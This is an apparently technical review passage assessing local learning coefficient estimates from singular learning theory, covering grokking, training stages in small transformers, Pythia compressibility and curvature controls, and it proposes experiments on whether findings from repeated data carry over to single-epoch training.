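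Grokking, or delayed generalization, depends even more on repetition. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 53, using 1,024 hidden neurons that squared their inputs and repeating the run with 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once, while validation accuracy stayed low for a long time. The LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed. Although the estimator used only training data, it provided information about unseen examples that the training loss did not.

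Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall as a move from a memorizing solution with a high λ to a generalizing one with a lower λ. Both have almost zero training loss, so the solution with the smaller λ has the lower free energy. This differs from the standard Bayesian phase transition, in which λ rises and the loss falls.

They also derive formulas for λ, but the formulas do not establish this order. For a network with K hidden neurons that adds modulo p, they predict

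generalizing solution: λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

memorizing solution: p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2.

With K = 1,024 and p = 53, the generalizing solution has λ = 80,896, while the memorizing one has at most 27,136. This is the reverse of the order Cullen and colleagues propose, but the two values are not comparable because the memorizing formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the second layer's weights. Cullen and colleagues add that the true λ of the generalizing solution is lower if some neurons are redundant. They confirmed that the final LLC estimate grows linearly with both K and p, but the evidence that λ falls comes from the measured curve rather than the formulas.

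The LLC estimate and the Hessian trace both peaked before the network generalized and then declined together. They diverged only after training and validation accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC estimate kept falling and the trace rose. So any warning of the transition in the LLC estimate was also present in the Hessian trace.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether the change in free energy is related to the time a network takes to grok. Of 500 networks trained to add modulo 53, 168 grokked. The logarithm of the time to grok was only weakly related to the change in free energy. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the direction of the relationship depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

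The hypothesis comes from the theory of chemical reaction rates. In Kramers's formula, however, the waiting time depends on the barrier between two states, not on the difference between them. Lakkapragada leaves estimating these barriers to future work.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues studied two transformers, a two-layer language model and a regression model, both trained on fresh data. They smoothed each LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve was nearly flat against the logarithm of the training step. Then they looked for changes in the model during each stage.

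| Model | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predictions approached the frequencies of token pairs |
| Language | 900–6,500 | The model learned common three- and four-token sequences and began to use token positions |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed in the second layer |
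| Language | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | The model learned to predict about zero, whatever the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the examples in its context |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | It became less accurate on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | This loss of robustness continued |
| Regression | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

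An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It works with a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. The two kinds of head began to connect during the second stage, before the circuit was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions.

These results show that stages in the LLC curve do not require repeated data. The evidence that the stages match changes in the model is weaker, because Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after they had drawn the boundaries. Something is usually changing early in training, so arbitrary boundaries might also match some changes. A stricter test would be to choose the measurements before drawing the boundaries, then compare those boundaries with randomly placed ones.

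The LLC estimate fell during the language model's third stage and during the regression model's third and fourth. In the regression model, many weights in the normalization layers shrank to zero during the same stages. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this made the output insensitive to many other parameters and so lowered the estimate. If they are right, a simple record of weight sizes would also have revealed the change. They don't fully explain why the estimate fell in the language model, and they say they have not established a causal link between degeneracy and structure.

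### Estimates for single attention heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* applies the estimator to one attention head at a time, so the sampler changes only that head's weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the heads' estimates gradually moved apart during training, and heads of the same type had similarly shaped curves and similar final values. Heads with high estimates tended to memorize "multigrams", which are common token sequences that may be interrupted by other tokens, while heads with low estimates tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or bracket matching.

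A second version of the estimate restricts the data instead of the weights. On computer code, changing the weights of the first layer's multigram heads affected the loss much less than changing those of the induction heads. The method also helped researchers find a multigram circuit that nobody had described before. Unlike conventional scores for finding induction heads, these estimates don't require researchers to know what they are looking for. According to the survey, the estimates take a lot of computation and have so far been demonstrated only on toy models. "Toy" here means small, since this model learned from real text.

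Susceptibilities measure how much a component's average loss under the localized posterior responds to a small change in the data. Garrett Baker and colleagues used them to interpret small language models, and later work applied them to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampling as the LLC estimate, so they also depend on γ and t.

### Compression of the Pythia models

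*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of LLC estimates with an independent measurement, compressibility. It covers Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. Later checkpoints were left out because the original training runs appeared unstable.

They first prove that λ determines how briefly a sender can transmit n samples to a receiver who has the same model family. The code works in two parts:

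1. Choose a finite set of distributions so that every distribution in the family is within a KL divergence of about 1/n of one of them.
2. Send the label of the distribution closest to the best fit. A distribution that occupies more of the parameter space gets a shorter label.
3. Send the samples in a code based on that distribution.

The volume law implies that the label has length λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term. The error from using a nearby distribution is also bounded. The proof assumes that the samples are independent and that the model family contains the true distribution.

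Quantization, a practical form of compression, rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. Urdshals and colleagues connect it to λ with a less formal argument. If neighbouring values are a distance h apart, each grid cell has a volume of about h^d. For the loss to rise by no more than ε, they require this volume to be at most that of the low-loss region, which is roughly ε^λ. The number of bits needed per weight is then about

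(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

For each checkpoint, researchers searched for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by at most 0.5. The number of intervals in that grid increased linearly with the estimated local learning coefficient, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every model, though the fits excluded some checkpoints.

Other forms of compression gave less consistent results:

- When they replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, models with higher estimates were mostly harder to compress, but the relationship levelled off late in training for the largest model.
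- Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected result. Noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated pattern, probably because the weights changed in size during training.
- When they removed attention heads, the loss curves were too irregular for a comparison.

The high R² for quantization is weaker evidence than it appears, because the LLC estimate and the grid size both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues found similar curves when they plotted the grid size against the training step instead of against the LLC estimate. A useful control would test whether the estimate predicts compressibility among checkpoints at the same training step, for example from runs with different random seeds.

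The estimated values of λ also do not fit the formula. They are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. At ε = 0.5, the formula gives half a millionth of a bit per weight for a model with a billion parameters and an estimate of 500. Even the highest possible λ, d/2, gives only half a bit per weight, but the coarsest usable grid in the experiment takes two. The constants that the formula omits must therefore account for most of the bits. Urdshals and colleagues themselves list the unrealistic size of the estimates as a serious problem.

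With t = 30 and γ = 300, γ/t is 10, compared with 4.6 for the two-layer language model. At a ratio of 10, localization is so strong that the estimates probably reflect ordinary curvature more than degeneracy.

The stages of the two-layer model did not reappear in the Pythia models above 70 million parameters, where the LLC estimate rose smoothly. Some stages may have ended before the first checkpoint, because Pythia had already seen about 4 billion tokens by step 2,000. Induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models where researchers first tracked them. A large model may also go through so many small transitions that their sum looks smooth.

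### Whether the estimates add anything to curvature

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran the most thorough controls. They studied how Pythia-1B learns to close nested brackets, using all 154 saved checkpoints. The final model chose the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. By altering or removing the outputs of the model's 144 components (attention heads and MLP layers), they identified 26 that perform the task. They used no geometric measurements to identify these components, so this evidence was independent of the geometric evidence.

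Standard SGLD chains moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Ji and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions and kept the samples in a region where the predictions barely changed.

Within that region, the LLC estimate measured almost entirely curvature. At t/γ = 10,000, everything beyond the quadratic approximation typically changed the estimate by only 0.03%. Each weight was measured in units of its typical size, so this ratio is not comparable with the earlier ones. The estimate also did not level off as t increased. It grew roughly as t^0.6 between t/γ = 10,000 and t/γ = 1,000,000, because the curvatures had no gap separating used directions from unused ones. One earlier explanation of small scaling exponents predicted similar growth, of about t^0.7, but for a whole model near a minimum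 rather than for single components on one task.

Ji and colleagues then compared the geometry with each component's causal effect, which they measured by removing the component and recording how much the predictions changed. The table gives median rank correlations between changes in the two from one checkpoint to the next, after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. The last column uses the median effect across all components instead of the component's own effect.

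| Measure for each component | Correlation with its own effect | Correlation with the median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature (Fisher trace) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| LLC estimate at large t, from curvature alone | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when the component's output is scaled | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model. The LLC estimate was more specific to each component, but for the 26 bracket components its correlation was only 0.09. Scaling a component's output gave by far the best measure, which is unsurprising because removing a component is the same as scaling its output to zero.

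When Ji and colleagues compared the values of total curvature and causal effect instead of their changes, the correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.15 once they controlled for loss, weight size and training step. Two training curves can therefore correlate strongly mainly because both follow the progress of training.

One result favours the ordinary SGLD estimate, which tracked the development of the model's internal record of how far back the last unmatched opening bracket was (correlation 0.46), whereas none of the local measures did. Ji and colleagues found that, beyond curvature, this estimate mostly reflects a trend shared across components, so it does not identify which ones perform the task. The study covers only one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates ranked components by importance moderately well on artificial brackets (0.64) but poorly on brackets in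 natural text (0.16).

Lakkapragada's experiments with polynomials show a similar dependence on curvature in a much simpler model. The expected value was half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower, especially for narrower ranges of inputs. This is probably because a high power such as x¹⁰⁰ is almost zero between −0.5 and 0.5, so its coefficient has almost no effect on the loss and adds little to the estimate. Lakkapragada suggests instead that a narrow range makes the model singular, but this cannot be the reason, because two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical.

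### Whether the estimates predict changes

An LLC estimate could be useful even if it measured only curvature, provided it gave advance warning of a new ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, concludes that the evidence for the LLC is "largely retrospective". Researchers have detected transitions and matched them to known events only after training, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. The survey makes the same criticism of most other early-warning signals taken from a network's internals.

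The peak before grokking could become a warning signal, but Cullen and colleagues identified it after seeing the whole curve. To test it, researchers would need to use some training runs to set a rule, such as "generalization begins within a certain number of steps after the peak", and then apply it to new runs before their outcomes are known. They would also need to count false alarms and compare the rule with one based on the Hessian trace.

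### The case for and against transfer

Some findings appear with both repeated and fresh data, but these studies tested others with only one of the two. A dash marks the untested setting.

| Finding | Repeated data | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| LLC estimate changes along with behaviour | Superposition, grokking | Two-layer language model, regression |
| Estimate rises while the loss falls | Superposition | Pythia |
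| Estimate falls late in training | Grokking | Regression |
| Higher learning rate lowers the estimate | ResNet18 | – |
| Estimate follows validation loss after training loss levels off | Grokking | – |
| Estimate rises as models become harder to compress | – | Pythia |
| Heads of the same type have similar estimates | – | Two-layer language model |

The best argument for transfer is that networks learn in a similar order under very different conditions. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints of language models with three architectures, including the transformer, and between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. In all the models, predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then those of pairs, and then those of longer sequences. Word frequency, sequence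 frequency and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities.

This matches the first two stages of the two-layer language model, so those stages are probably not limited to small networks. The comparison includes models that repeated their data. One group of GPT-2 models had processed about 134 billion tokens by step 256,000, or roughly 15 passes over a collection of 9 billion tokens. However, the first pass took about 17,000 steps, and other models showed the same pattern within 4,000 steps, so most of the shift probably happened before any text was repeated. Michaelov and colleagues measured only predictions, so their results support a common order of learning but not a common LLC curve.

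The argument against transfer is that grokking and the ResNet18 results depend on the training loss being close to zero, which never happens in single-epoch training. At that point, many solutions fit the data equally well, and differences in complexity or in the optimizer's noise can determine which one training finds. A single-epoch language model's loss is still falling when training stops, and the remaining differences in loss can outweigh very large differences in λ, as calculated earlier. The grokking curve has no direct counterpart either, because training and validation loss barely differ during a single pass.

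On balance, there is a good case that the order in which networks learn simple patterns carries over to single-epoch language models, and a fair case for using LLC curves to find when these models are changing. The case that their training moves towards solutions with a lower λ is poor, because the main evidence for it comes from networks that have already fitted a fixed data set.

Training the same model on repeated and unrepeated data could separate the effect of repetition from that of the task. The regression task of Carroll and colleagues would suit this experiment well. One run would see 153.6 million new sequences, as theirs did, and the other would see 1.5 million sequences about 100 times each. Modular addition would not work because there are only 2,809 pairs of numbers modulo 53, and batches of 128 would use them all within 22 steps.

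The comparison should pair checkpoints by their loss on held-out data, not by their number of steps. The estimator should use the same held-out sequences, t and γ for both runs, so that any difference in the estimates comes from the weights. Recording weight sizes and the Hessian trace would show whether the LLC estimate provides information that they don't. Nakkiran and colleagues made a similar comparison of image classifiers, but measured prediction errors, not the LLC.

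If the estimates agree until the second run starts to memorize its sequences and differ afterward, findings from repeated data should carry over only from the period before memorization. If they differ well before that, even at equal loss, repetition itself affects which solutions training finds. Running the same comparison on a small language model would then test whether the answer depends on the task.
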